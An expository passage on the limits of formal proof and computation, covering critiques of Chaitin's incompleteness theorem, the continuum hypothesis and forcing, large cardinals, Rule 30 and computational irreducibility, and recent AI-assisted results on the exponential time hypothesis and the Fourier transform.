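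### The dispute over what the theorem means

Chaitin drew a much broader conclusion from his theorem. In *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974), he set out to measure how hard theorems are to prove by the number of bits of axioms they require. In *Godel's Theorem and Information* (1982), he argued that axioms cannot yield a theorem that contains more information than they do. He compared attempting this to trying to derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. On this view, incompleteness is natural and widespread, and a reasoner needs more axioms to prove theorems that contain more information. That would limit even a very capable AI that worked only from ZFC.

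If "information" means Kolmogorov complexity, the principle is false. ZFC proves that n = n for every whole number n. For a typical million-digit number, that statement has a complexity of more than three million bits, far more than the axioms. Salehi recounts that the philosopher Don Fallis made the general point in 1996. A sound theory has infinitely many theorems, and only finitely many of them can be less complex than the theory. So the complexity of ZFC's axioms does not limit how much mathematics an AI could derive from them.

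Raatikainen (*On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, 1998) traces the mistake to a confusion between using words and mentioning them. The word "Boston" has only six letters, though it names a city of hundreds of thousands of people. Similarly, a short sentence can state that a string is extremely complex. Chaitin's theorem restricts which sentences of this kind a theory can prove, whereas the principle about pounds of axioms compares the complexity of the sentences themselves.

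A theory's limit, the largest complexity it can prove of any string, may not measure the theory's power. The logician Michiel van Lambalgen criticized Chaitin's interpretation early on, in *Algorithmic information theory* (1989). According to Raatikainen, van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength, all between Peano arithmetic and set theory, have the same limit.

Raatikainen shows that, when all programs are listed in order, the limit is set by the first one that never halts but that the theory cannot prove never halts. For any given string, the theory cannot rule out that this program will print it, so the theory cannot prove that the string's shortest program comes later in the list. Where the non-halting program falls in the list reveals little about what else the theory can prove. Raatikainen even shows how to order the programs so that the limit is zero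 for ZFC and every weaker theory.

He concedes that such an ordering is artificial, but he gives another example that works with any ordering. Adding very complicated definitions to a simple theory of arithmetic makes its axioms far more complex, but the theory still proves the same facts about numbers, so its limit stays the same. Chaitin's proof shows only that a theory's limit cannot be much higher than the complexity of its axioms, and the limit may be far lower.

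Raatikainen (2000) quotes Chaitin as calling his result about Omega "the strongest possible version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem". But anyone who could solve the halting problem could compute every bit of Omega, so in that sense Omega is no harder to compute than the problem Turing had already shown to be unsolvable. Chaitin has also called some mathematical facts "true for no reason" because they do not follow from anything simpler than themselves. Raatikainen replied in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that many simple theorems follow only from axioms more complex than they are, and that nobody would call those theorems true for no reason.

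In 1992 Chaitin narrowed his principle to theorems about the complexity of a specific object, which Salehi considers a restatement of the incompleteness theorem. Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen tried to save the original principle in 2005 by subtracting a statement's length from its complexity. Salehi found a counterexample using the fact that every theory proves "if a contradiction is true, then S" for any statement S. The words added to S change the difference between complexity and length by at most a fixed amount, so that difference can be arbitrarily large for provable statements.

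Salehi also proves that no measure in whole numbers, such as a count of bits, can do what Chaitin wanted. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a contradiction must weigh at least as much as any theory. A logical truth follows from every theory, so it can weigh no more than any of them. Every theory's weight must therefore be one of the finitely many whole numbers between these two weights. But there are infinitely many theories of arithmetic, each stronger than the last, so infinitely many of them must share a weight. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) offers a new defence of Chaitin's view, but describes the resulting statement as significantly weaker than the original principle.

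## The continuum hypothesis and the search for new axioms

The continuum hypothesis concerns how many real numbers there are or, equivalently, how many points lie on a line. It came out of ordinary mathematics, whereas most of the unprovable statements described so far concern programs and strings that nobody would have asked about otherwise. Georg Cantor proposed it in 1878, and Hilbert put it first on his list of open problems in 1900, decades before anyone proved that ZFC cannot settle it.

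### Sizes of infinite sets

Two sets have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. The whole numbers pair off with the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6), so these sets have the same size although one contains the other. The real numbers, which include every infinite decimal, are too numerous to pair off with the whole numbers. Cantor's diagonal argument of 1891 shows why. Suppose someone claims to have a complete numbered list of the decimals between 0 and 1:

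| Place on the list | Decimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.**5**182… |
| 2 | 0.3**3**33… |
| 3 | 0.14**1**5… |
| 4 | 0.000**7**… |

We can form a new decimal from the digits on the diagonal by writing a 4 wherever the digit is 5 and a 5 everywhere else. Here it begins 0.4555. It differs from the first number in the first decimal place, from the second in the second place, and so on, so it isn't on the list. The same method produces a missing number for any other list. Turing used a version of it in 1936 in his proof about machines that print forever.

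*Forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (Asperó and Schindler, 2025) gives the general argument that every set has more subsets than members. Suppose each member of a set X is matched with a subset of X, leaving no subset out. Let A contain exactly those members of X that do not belong to the subset matched with them. Some member y must be matched with A, but then y belongs to A if and only if it doesn't, which is a contradiction. The set of all subsets of an infinite set is therefore a larger infinite set, so there is no largest size.

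Set theorists call the size of the set of whole numbers ℵ₀ ("aleph-zero"), the next infinite size ℵ₁, the one after that ℵ₂, and so on. The number of real numbers, called the continuum, equals the number of sets of whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that the continuum is ℵ₁. In other words, every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers.

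### The constructible universe

In ZFC, sets appear in stages. The first stage is empty, and each later one contains every subset of the stage before, so the finite stages have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on members. Infinite stages follow, indexed by numbers called ordinals. Every set of whole numbers appears soon after the finite stages. The axioms guarantee that all these sets exist but leave much undecided about which sets they are, and therefore about how many there are.

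Gödel studied a thinner universe, L, made up of what he called constructible sets. Each stage of L adds only the subsets that a formula can define from sets already present. Gödel proved that all the axioms of ZFC are true in L. There are only ℵ₀ formulas, so any stage that comes after countably many others (at most ℵ₀) contains only countably many sets. He showed that every set of whole numbers in L appears at one of these early stages. There are ℵ₁ such stages, so L contains only ℵ₁ sets of whole numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is true there.

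If ZFC could refute the hypothesis, the refutation would also work in L, where the hypothesis is true, and ZFC would be inconsistent. Van Atten and Kennedy write in *Gödel's Modernism* that Gödel found the essential proof during the night of 14 to 15 June 1937. He announced the result in 1938.

This doesn't prove the hypothesis, because there may be sets outside L. Under the axiom "V = L", where V is the universe of all sets, there are none. This axiom would make the continuum hypothesis true, but many set theorists reject it as too restrictive. In 1961 Dana Scott proved that it conflicts with the existence of measurable cardinals, a kind of very large infinite size.

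### Forcing

To show that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis, one needs a universe in which the axioms are true and the hypothesis is false. John Shepherdson showed in 1953 that Gödel's method of looking for a smaller universe inside a given one could not supply it. In 1963 Paul Cohen found a way to enlarge a universe instead, which he called forcing. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Start with a countable collection M of sets in which the axioms are true. Seen from outside, M has only countably many real numbers and lacks most of them. But M contains no numbering of its real numbers, so inside M they are uncountable.
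2. Build a new infinite sequence of 0s and 1s out of finite pieces, such as 0110. M determines a list of requirements, each of which any finite piece can be extended to meet. One is that the sequence should somewhere have 10,001 zeros in a row. Others are that it should differ from this or that sequence in M.
3. Since M is countable, there are only countably many requirements. Take them one at a time and lengthen the piece to meet each. The finished sequence meets them all, so it differs from every sequence in M.
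4. Add the sequence to M, along with everything that one can build from it and the sets in M. Cohen proved that the axioms of ZFC are still true in the enlarged collection.

Adding ℵ₂ new sequences to M at once, with ℵ₂ as defined in M, makes the continuum hypothesis false. Cohen showed that infinite sizes that were different in M remain different after this enlargement, so there are now at least ℵ₂ real numbers. A different enlargement can make the hypothesis true by adding a pairing between ℵ₁ and the real numbers. ZFC cannot prove that a suitable M exists for all its axioms together, but it can prove that one exists for any finite set of them, which is enough because any proof uses only finitely many axioms.

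Forcing can also give the continuum the size ℵ₃, ℵ₁₅₅ or almost any other. One exception is ℵ_ω, the smallest size larger than ℵₙ for every whole number n.

Set theorists have since shown with forcing that ZFC leaves many other questions about infinite sets open, and AI has begun to prove results about what axioms leave open. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* accompanied a large release of results by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. One result settled a question more than a century old by proving that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. Under this principle, a set divided into parts never has more parts than members. This is easy to prove with the axiom of choice, which allows us to pick a member from every part. The set theorist Asaf Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution but refused to hand it over. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle,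 and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) complained that the paper presenting the proof was so badly written that he could not make out its strategy, although it came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

### Why large cardinals do not settle it

The best-studied new axioms assert that there are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. These large cardinal axioms increase in strength from inaccessible cardinals through measurable and Woodin cardinals to supercompact cardinals and beyond. Each axiom implies that ZFC together with the weaker ones is consistent, and even the weakest implies that ZFC itself is consistent.

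In 1967 Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed why large cardinal axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis. A measurable cardinal κ remains measurable after any forcing with fewer than κ conditions, and forcings this small can make the hypothesis true or false. A universe with a measurable cardinal can therefore be extended to one where the hypothesis is true and to another where it is false, with the cardinal still measurable in both. The same reasoning works for the other standard large cardinals.

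Large cardinal axioms settle many questions about definable sets of real numbers. In the mid-1980s Hugh Woodin proved that if there are arbitrarily large Woodin cardinals, forcing cannot change any truth about L(ℝ), the smallest universe that contains all real numbers and all ordinals. According to Asperó and Schindler, all of classical analysis takes place there. Under the same assumption, every infinite set of real numbers in L(ℝ) is either countable or as large as the continuum, so any counterexample to the continuum hypothesis would lie outside L(ℝ), beyond all the usual ways of defining sets of real numbers.

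### Why arithmetic is different

Forcing can add real numbers but never whole numbers. A statement that concerns only whole numbers therefore keeps its truth value after forcing, and its truth value in L is also the same. Joseph Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem of 1961 extends this to many statements about infinite sets of whole numbers, including those that begin "for every set A there is a set B such that" and continue with ordinary arithmetic. The theorem does not cover the continuum hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about sets of real numbers.

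The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, is within its reach. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H × ln H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.32. A calculation could confirm any counterexample to this bound.

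The kind of independence that Cohen discovered therefore could not explain anyone's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis could still have been independent of ZFC in the way Gödel discovered, but only if it was true, since ZFC could verify any counterexample. AI helped to find a proof in November 2026.

Absoluteness also means that adding the continuum hypothesis to ZFC yields no new theorems of arithmetic. Suppose that ZFC and the hypothesis together prove some statement about whole numbers. Both are true in L, so the statement is true in L. L has the same whole numbers as the full universe, so the statement is true there too. This argument uses only ZFC, so ZFC proves the statement without the hypothesis. Forcing gives the same result for the negation of the hypothesis. So no calculation, however large, could be evidence for or against the hypothesis.

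### Forcing axioms and ℵ₂

One can always meet countably many requirements, as in step 3 above. Under a forcing axiom, one can meet ℵ₁ of them for certain kinds of forcing. Given any list of ℵ₁ infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, one can require a new sequence to differ from each. If a forcing axiom guarantees a sequence that meets all these requirements, the list was incomplete. Cantor's argument shows that no list of length ℵ₀ contains every real number. This one shows the same for ℵ₁, so the continuum hypothesis is false under such an axiom.

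Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah introduced the strongest axiom of this sort, Martin's Maximum, in 1984. It applies to the widest possible class of forcings and implies that the continuum is exactly ℵ₂. In the 1990s Woodin proposed a different axiom, written (∗), under which the subsets of ℵ₁ are those produced by one particular forcing over L(ℝ). It also implies that the continuum is ℵ₂, but for more than twenty years nobody knew whether the two axioms were compatible.

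Asperó and Schindler proved that a slightly strengthened form of Martin's Maximum implies (∗) in *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (∗)* (2019, published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2021). They regard the result as strong evidence that the continuum is ℵ₂, because it connects two natural axioms. But both axioms express the idea that whatever forcing could bring about (within limits) should already be true, so the result offers little support for either axiom to a mathematician who sees no reason to believe that idea.

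The idea also fails when extended to sets of size up to ℵ₂. The same kind of completeness would then require both the continuum hypothesis and its negation to be true, because forcing can bring about either. Asperó and Schindler conclude that no equally natural axiom makes the continuum ℵ₃, which strengthens their case for ℵ₂. A critic could reply that a principle that leads to contradiction one level up needs a better justification at the level where it happens to work.

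### Ultimate L

Around 2000 Woodin argued that the continuum hypothesis was false, but he now favours a programme that would make it true. Set theorists had built a series of universes that resemble L but contain larger and larger cardinals. Woodin found that if such a universe could contain a supercompact cardinal, it could contain essentially all the larger ones too. Under the axiom "V = Ultimate L", the universe of all sets is, roughly, of this kind. The axiom implies the continuum hypothesis and would resolve nearly all the questions that forcing leaves open.

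Nobody knows whether the programme can succeed, because it depends on unproved conjectures. In *Towards an ultimate version of L*, Woodin warned that the evidence might turn out to be the prelude to a refutation.

One of these conjectures concerns HOD, a universe that Gödel also defined. It consists of the sets that a formula can define using ordinals, as long as their members, their members' members and so on can be defined in the same way. Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, a type above the supercompact ones, then HOD is either very close to the full universe or very far from it. His HOD Conjecture says that ZFC with an extendible cardinal proves that HOD is very close. A weak form of the conjecture on which Ultimate L depends would imply a weak form of the HOD Conjecture.

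### Exacting cardinals

*Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke, 2024) presents the most serious recent challenge. It involves maps that preserve truth, meaning that any statement true of some sets is also true of the sets the map sends them to. William Reinhardt suggested in his 1968 thesis that such a map might take the whole universe into itself while moving at least one set. Kenneth Kunen soon proved that the axiom of choice rules this out.

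An exacting cardinal λ keeps part of Reinhardt's idea. Every stage of the universe above λ must have a part that contains λ and every set that appears before stage λ. The same statements about the part's members must be true in the part and in the whole stage. There must also be a map from this part into the whole stage that preserves truth, keeps λ fixed and moves something below λ.

Aguilera and colleagues proved that exacting cardinals are consistent with ZFC if an older axiom, I0, is. They also proved that if an exacting cardinal exists, the full universe cannot equal HOD. If ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one, the HOD Conjecture is false, and so is the conjecture on which Ultimate L depends. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025), by the same three mathematicians and Gabriel Goldberg, proved the consistency of exacting cardinals from a weaker axiom, I2.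 It also showed that an exacting cardinal below an extendible one does not conflict with the HOD Conjecture.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025), Joan Bagaria described a region where the universe becomes too wild to equal HOD, Woodin urged great caution, and Goldberg pointed out that surprises are common in the study of the infinite. Goldberg's own work with Douglas Blue produced a surprise in 2026. They defined "cover exacting" cardinals, which have about as good a claim to being natural as exacting cardinals and are also consistent if I0 is, but cannot exist above an extendible cardinal. In November, *On cover exacting cardinals* (Lücke and Poveda, 2026) strengthened this result with a proof, found without AI, that a much weaker cardinal below also rules them out.

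Two large cardinal axioms can each be consistent and still contradict each other. The consistency of exacting cardinals on their own is therefore only weak evidence that one can exist above an extendible cardinal. *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (Lücke and Poveda, 2026) lists whether one can as an open question. It also shows that exacting cardinals survive small forcings, so they cannot settle the continuum hypothesis directly. Exacting cardinals could, however, undermine Ultimate L as a reason to believe the hypothesis.

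A superhuman AI might make progress here because the HOD Conjecture is the claim that a certain proof exists. If the conjecture is true, a long enough search will find the proof, and Lean could check it. Refuting the conjecture is harder in principle. Aguilera and colleagues explain that its negation amounts to a claim that a theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, one can prove that claim only from stronger assumptions, so anyone who relied on the refutation would first have to believe that those assumptions were consistent.

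### Whether the question has an answer

According to Quanta Magazine's *How many numbers exist* (2021), most set theorists consider it a profound misconception to infer from the work of Gödel and Cohen, as some people do, that the question of whether the continuum hypothesis is true has no answer. Two versions of the no-answer view are more careful and have had serious defenders.

Joel David Hamkins argued in *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2012) that there are many universes of sets, each with its own concept of set, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. He thinks set theorists have already answered the question, because they know in detail how to pass from one kind of universe to the other. He doubts that anyone will find an obviously true axiom that proves or refutes the hypothesis, because set theorists have so much experience of both kinds of universe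 that they would not accept an axiom as obvious if it implied that one kind was an illusion.

Believers in a single universe of sets can explain set theorists' experience of different universes as experience of incomplete copies of the real one. Cohen's construction starts from a countable collection of sets, which lacks almost all the real numbers. Nobody can carry out the construction on the universe of all sets, because no sequence meets all the requirements it would then have to meet.

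Hamkins has also questioned how much a feeling of obviousness is worth. In a September talk at the University of Notre Dame, *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2026) presented a thought experiment about the history of calculus. Newton and Leibniz reasoned with infinitely small numbers. If mathematicians had made those numbers rigorous early on, they would have wanted axioms that pick out a single number system containing them. The continuum hypothesis makes a natural system of this kind unique, whereas without it there may be many. Mathematicians might then have adopted the hypothesis as a basic axiom, and would now find it as natural as the axiom of choice.

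The logician Solomon Feferman thought arithmetic was definite but the continuum hypothesis was not, because the idea of an arbitrary set of whole numbers is too vague. He proposed a theory that assumes "P or not P" for statements about whole numbers but not for statements about all sets of real numbers. He conjectured that this theory cannot prove "the continuum hypothesis is true or it is false", and Michael Rathjen proved this in 2016. The result makes Feferman's position precise, but only someone who already doubts that statements like the continuum hypothesis must be true or false has a reason to start from his theory.

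Asperó and Schindler argue that it is hard to accept arithmetic and stop there. The Paris–Harrington theorem concerns only finite sets, but its proof uses infinite ones. Harvey Friedman showed that proving Borel determinacy, a theorem about infinite games, requires ℵ₁ infinite stages of the universe of sets. The continuum hypothesis is about sets that appear only two stages after the finite ones, so someone who accepts all those later stages seems committed to the view that it has an answer. Feferman could reply that one may use sets in a proof without supposing that every question about them has an answer.

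### What would justify a new axiom

Some axioms seem to follow from the concept of set. If a set is any collection of things, for instance, then two sets with the same members are the same set. The picture of sets appearing in stages that go on as far as possible also supports the existence of the smaller large cardinals, but it gives much less guidance about the continuum. In Scientific American's *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians*, the set theorist Stevo Todorcevic said that the candidates for new axioms are not self-evident, at least at present.

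Gödel suggested in 1947 that one could also judge an axiom by its consequences, as physicists judge a hypothesis. The best example is an assumption about infinite games in which two players take turns choosing whole numbers and the resulting sequence decides who wins. The assumption is that one player always has a winning strategy when the winning sequences form a definable set. Set theorists found that they could use it to prove a great deal about definable sets of real numbers. In the 1980s Donald Martin, John Steel and Woodin derived it from large cardinals, which people had proposed for other reasons. But this result supports Martin's Maximum and Ultimate L equally, since both are meant to hold alongside those cardinals.

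A superhuman AI could find far more consequences of the candidate axioms than people can. It might rule out a candidate by deriving a contradiction from it, as Kunen did with Reinhardt's proposal. It might also prove or refute the conjectures behind Ultimate L. But more theorems may not be enough, since Woodin, Asperó, Schindler and Hamkins already know most of the same theorems and still disagree. The AI could not test the continuum hypothesis by calculation. Correct predictions about whole numbers would count in favour of a strong axiom, but they would not settle the hypothesis, because forcing could change whether it holds without changing any of those predictions.

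An AI might instead find an axiom that is evident once somebody has thought of it. Van Atten and Kennedy argue that a statement independent of ZFC either follows from some evident extension of ZFC or is undecidable by human reason altogether, and that nobody knows which is true of the continuum hypothesis. They reason that anyone who settles a question must do so from evident axioms, which one could then add to ZFC. If an axiom were evident only to a better mind than ours, an AI might be able to settle the question even though humans could not. If Feferman was right, there is no fact for the AI to discover. Lean can check that a theorem follows from an axiom but not that the axiom is true, so people who did not find the AI's axiom evident would have to judge it by its consequences or trust the AI.

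## Rule 30, the exponential time hypothesis and the question of shortcuts

No calculation can settle the continuum hypothesis. Many other questions have answers that anyone could calculate given enough time, but there may be a shortcut. Computer scientists have proved that some problems have no large shortcut. For many other problems, they could only conjecture that none exists, and in late 2026 AI models refuted some of these conjectures and proved others.

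### Two simple rules

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, which Stephen Wolfram began to study in the early 1980s, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. These are three of them:

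| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule's number comes from reading its results in binary, so 00011110 is 30. Starting from a single black cell, Rules 30 and 90 produce these rows, with endless white cells on both sides:

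| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 10100000101 |

Row 3 of Rule 30 is calculated from row 2 with two white cells added at each end, 001100100. The overlapping groups of three cells are 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010 and 100, which the table turns into 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

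Rule 90 makes a cell black exactly when its two neighbours differ. Its rows match Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. Odd numbers correspond to black cells and even numbers to white ones, with an extra white cell between each pair of neighbours. By an old theorem, entry k of row t, with entries numbered from 0, is odd if and only if t has a 1 in every binary place where k has one. Row t therefore has 2^n black cells, where n is the number of 1s in t when written in binary. One million has seven 1s in binary, so row 1,000,000 has 128 black cells, and a person can find them all with pencil and paper. Working through the rows one by one would mean filling in about a trillion cells.

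Wolfram found no such formula for Rule 30. The left edge is regular, with rows from row 2 on beginning alternately with 1100 and 1101. But the column below the first black cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, looks like a series of coin tosses, and Wolfram's software company used it to generate random numbers.

### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" for processes like this. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than it takes to run it step by step. The word "substantially" matters because small savings are always possible. The colour of a cell four steps from now depends on nine cells in the present row, so someone with a table of 2⁹ = 512 entries can skip three rows out of every four.

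In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions about the central column of Rule 30. Does it ever begin to repeat? Do black and white turn up equally often in the long run? Does finding the nth cell always take work at least proportional to n? The third question is whether the column is irreducible. Wolfram expected that it is, but at the time this was a conjecture. Even the first question was open, although Erica Jen had proved decades earlier that no two neighbouring columns can both repeat.

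Failure to find a pattern is weak evidence that none exists. For example, formulas published in the 1990s give distant binary digits of π without storing the earlier ones. A better mathematician, human or artificial, might find something comparable for Rule 30.

Even if Rule 30 is irreducible, its outcomes are knowable. Anyone can learn the colour of the billionth cell by running the rule for long enough, and a faster computer will find it sooner. Irreducibility would stop even a superhuman AI from finding the colour much sooner than an equally fast machine that runs the rule step by step.

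### Rule 110

More is known about Rule 110. In the 1990s Matthew Cook, then Wolfram's assistant, proved that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. He published the proof in 2004. On a suitable repeating background, Rule 110 produces small patterns that travel sideways at constant speeds and change when they collide. Cook arranged streams of these patterns so that their collisions imitate a simple system for rewriting strings of 0s and 1s. At each step, the system deletes the string's first symbol and moves to the next item in a fixed circular list, which it adds to the end of the string if the deleted symbol was 1. Systems of this type can imitate any Turing machine, so Rule 110 can too.

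Because Rule 110 is universal, some questions about it are undecidable. No program can determine, for every starting row with a finite description, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Some starting rows are still easy to predict, such as a row of white cells, which stays white forever. Universality also does not show that finding the state after a given number of steps takes many steps, because a universal machine also runs programs whose results have simple formulas.

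Cook's construction was exponentially slower than the Turing machines it imitated. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found one with only a polynomial slowdown, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the original machine's. They concluded that predicting Rule 110 is "P-complete". P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a polynomial number of steps, and a P-complete problem is one of the hardest in P to divide among many processors. If a huge number of processors working together could compute Rule 110's distant rows far faster than row by row, they could achieve a similar speedup on every problem in P. Most experts think this is impossible, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem also does not rule out a single-processor program that needs much less work than filling in every row.

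### Predicting less, but faster

Predicting how water will flow through a pipe doesn't require tracking every molecule. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether ignoring details also makes cellular automata easier to predict. They divided a row into blocks of two, three or four cells, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a simpler rule that would predict the blocks' colours without using the cells inside.

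Rule 146 shows how this can work. It makes a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the other two cells in the group of three are white. The resulting patterns look disordered. But the cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with a block counted as black only if all three of its cells are black. Rule 146 produces three black cells in a row only from five black cells in a row, as one can check from its table of results. Over three steps, therefore, a block ends up black if and only if it and the blocks on either side all started black. This means the blocks follow Rule 128, with each round of Rule 128 covering three steps of Rule 146. Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut, since a block is black after t rounds exactly when all the blocks within t places of it were black at the start.

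Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description of this sort for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 110 was one of them, so even a universal automaton can have large-scale features that a simpler rule predicts. They found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30. They suspected that larger blocks might work for these too, but the number of possible descriptions grows so fast with block size that they could not search further.

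The 240 successes vary in value. With Rule 146, almost every block is white within a few rounds if the starting row is random, so the coarse description is accurate but gives very little information. Some of the simpler rules were also hard to predict. Still, the experiment refutes the idea that an irreducible process must be unpredictable in every respect. Choosing which features to predict is part of a scientist's skill, and a superhuman AI might find useful descriptions that people have missed.

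### The time hierarchy theorem

Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no large shortcut. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem, which roughly means that programs can solve more problems if they have more time. For instance, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

The proof resembles the one for the halting problem, with a time limit added. The question is whether a program P, given its own text of n symbols, answers yes within n² steps. One can find out by running P for n² steps. Counting the steps adds some work, but n³ steps are more than enough for long texts. Suppose a program F could always answer the question in slightly fewer than n² steps. Reversing F's answers would give a second program that still finishes within the limit. Given its own text, the second program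 would answer the opposite of what F says about it. F would therefore be wrong about that program, just as the supposed halting tester was wrong about the program built from it, so F cannot exist.

The same argument works for much larger limits, including exponential ones. It also proves a limit on shortcuts for Rule 110, because Neary and Woods's construction simulates Turing machines with only polynomial slowdown. A step number such as 1,000,000,000 has only ten digits. If a program could predict Rule 110 from every starting row in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the row's description and the number of digits in the step number, it could also predict every Turing machine that quickly. The time hierarchy theorem rules this out. Similarly, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that working out who wins from every position in a version of chess on an n × n board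 takes a number of steps exponential in a power of n.

These formal limits concern methods that work for every input, so many individual chess positions may still be easy. Few of the problems people most want to solve are known to be hard in this way. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that his field lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds and relied instead on assumptions such as the strong exponential time hypothesis. He conceded that some might be false but thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon.

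### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. It starts with n statements and a list of conditions, each mentioning up to three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some combination of true and false statements meets every condition. A truth table has 2ⁿ rows, one for each combination. By 2026 better methods had reduced the number of steps to about 1.31ⁿ, which is still exponential.

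In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this kind of improvement has a limit. Under their exponential time hypothesis (ETH), there is a fixed number c greater than 0 such that every program for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Under the strong version, the number of steps needed approaches 2ⁿ as each condition is allowed to mention more statements. Researchers have used both versions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger.

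Both versions are false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own on the same day. Both companies' models had found a faster algorithm on 16 October, and Anthropic's did so without human input. As Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's cost is, apart from a polynomial factor, at most

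2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. It works for conditions of any fixed length and can even count the solutions. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the cost eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c greater than 0, which is what ETH said could not happen. Lean has checked a slightly weaker bound that also refutes ETH. Simpler proofs soon followed, including an elementary one that Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a month later.

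But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million statements and about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Szeider showed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination when there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ statements and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the visible universe has about 80, so no computer could store an input on which the algorithm saves time.

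The programs that engineers use often solve instances with millions of statements, because instances from real problems tend to have structure the programs can exploit. The programs also learn a new condition from each dead end, which keeps them from repeating the same mistake. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of the new algorithm would ever beat these programs. ETH was a claim about what happens as n goes to infinity, and it was a poor guide to practical difficulty both before and after its refutation.

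The new algorithm also doesn't help with many related problems. Suppose a travelling salesman wants the shortest tour of n cities. Writing this as a 3-SAT problem already takes n² statements such as "the tour reaches Paris third". The best known method for finding the tour takes about 2ⁿ steps, so an algorithm that takes only slightly fewer than 2 to the power of n² steps would be slower. The hundreds of results that assumed ETH now need another argument, though many of their conclusions may still be true.

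### The Fourier transform and matrix multiplication

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Doing this directly for N measurements takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which became famous in the 1960s, needs only about N log N. For a million measurements, it reduces a trillion operations to around 20 million. For about sixty years, nobody improved on N log N by more than a constant factor.

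On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a very slightly better algorithm, which replaced log N with log N to a power just below 1. On 24 November it released a much larger improvement and a proof that little further improvement is possible. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, gives the new cost as N(log N)^(1/2 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as N grows. The lower bound has the same form and applies to circuits in which every operation adds fixed multiples of earlier results, as the fast Fourier transform does. A program that used other operations might conceivably do better.

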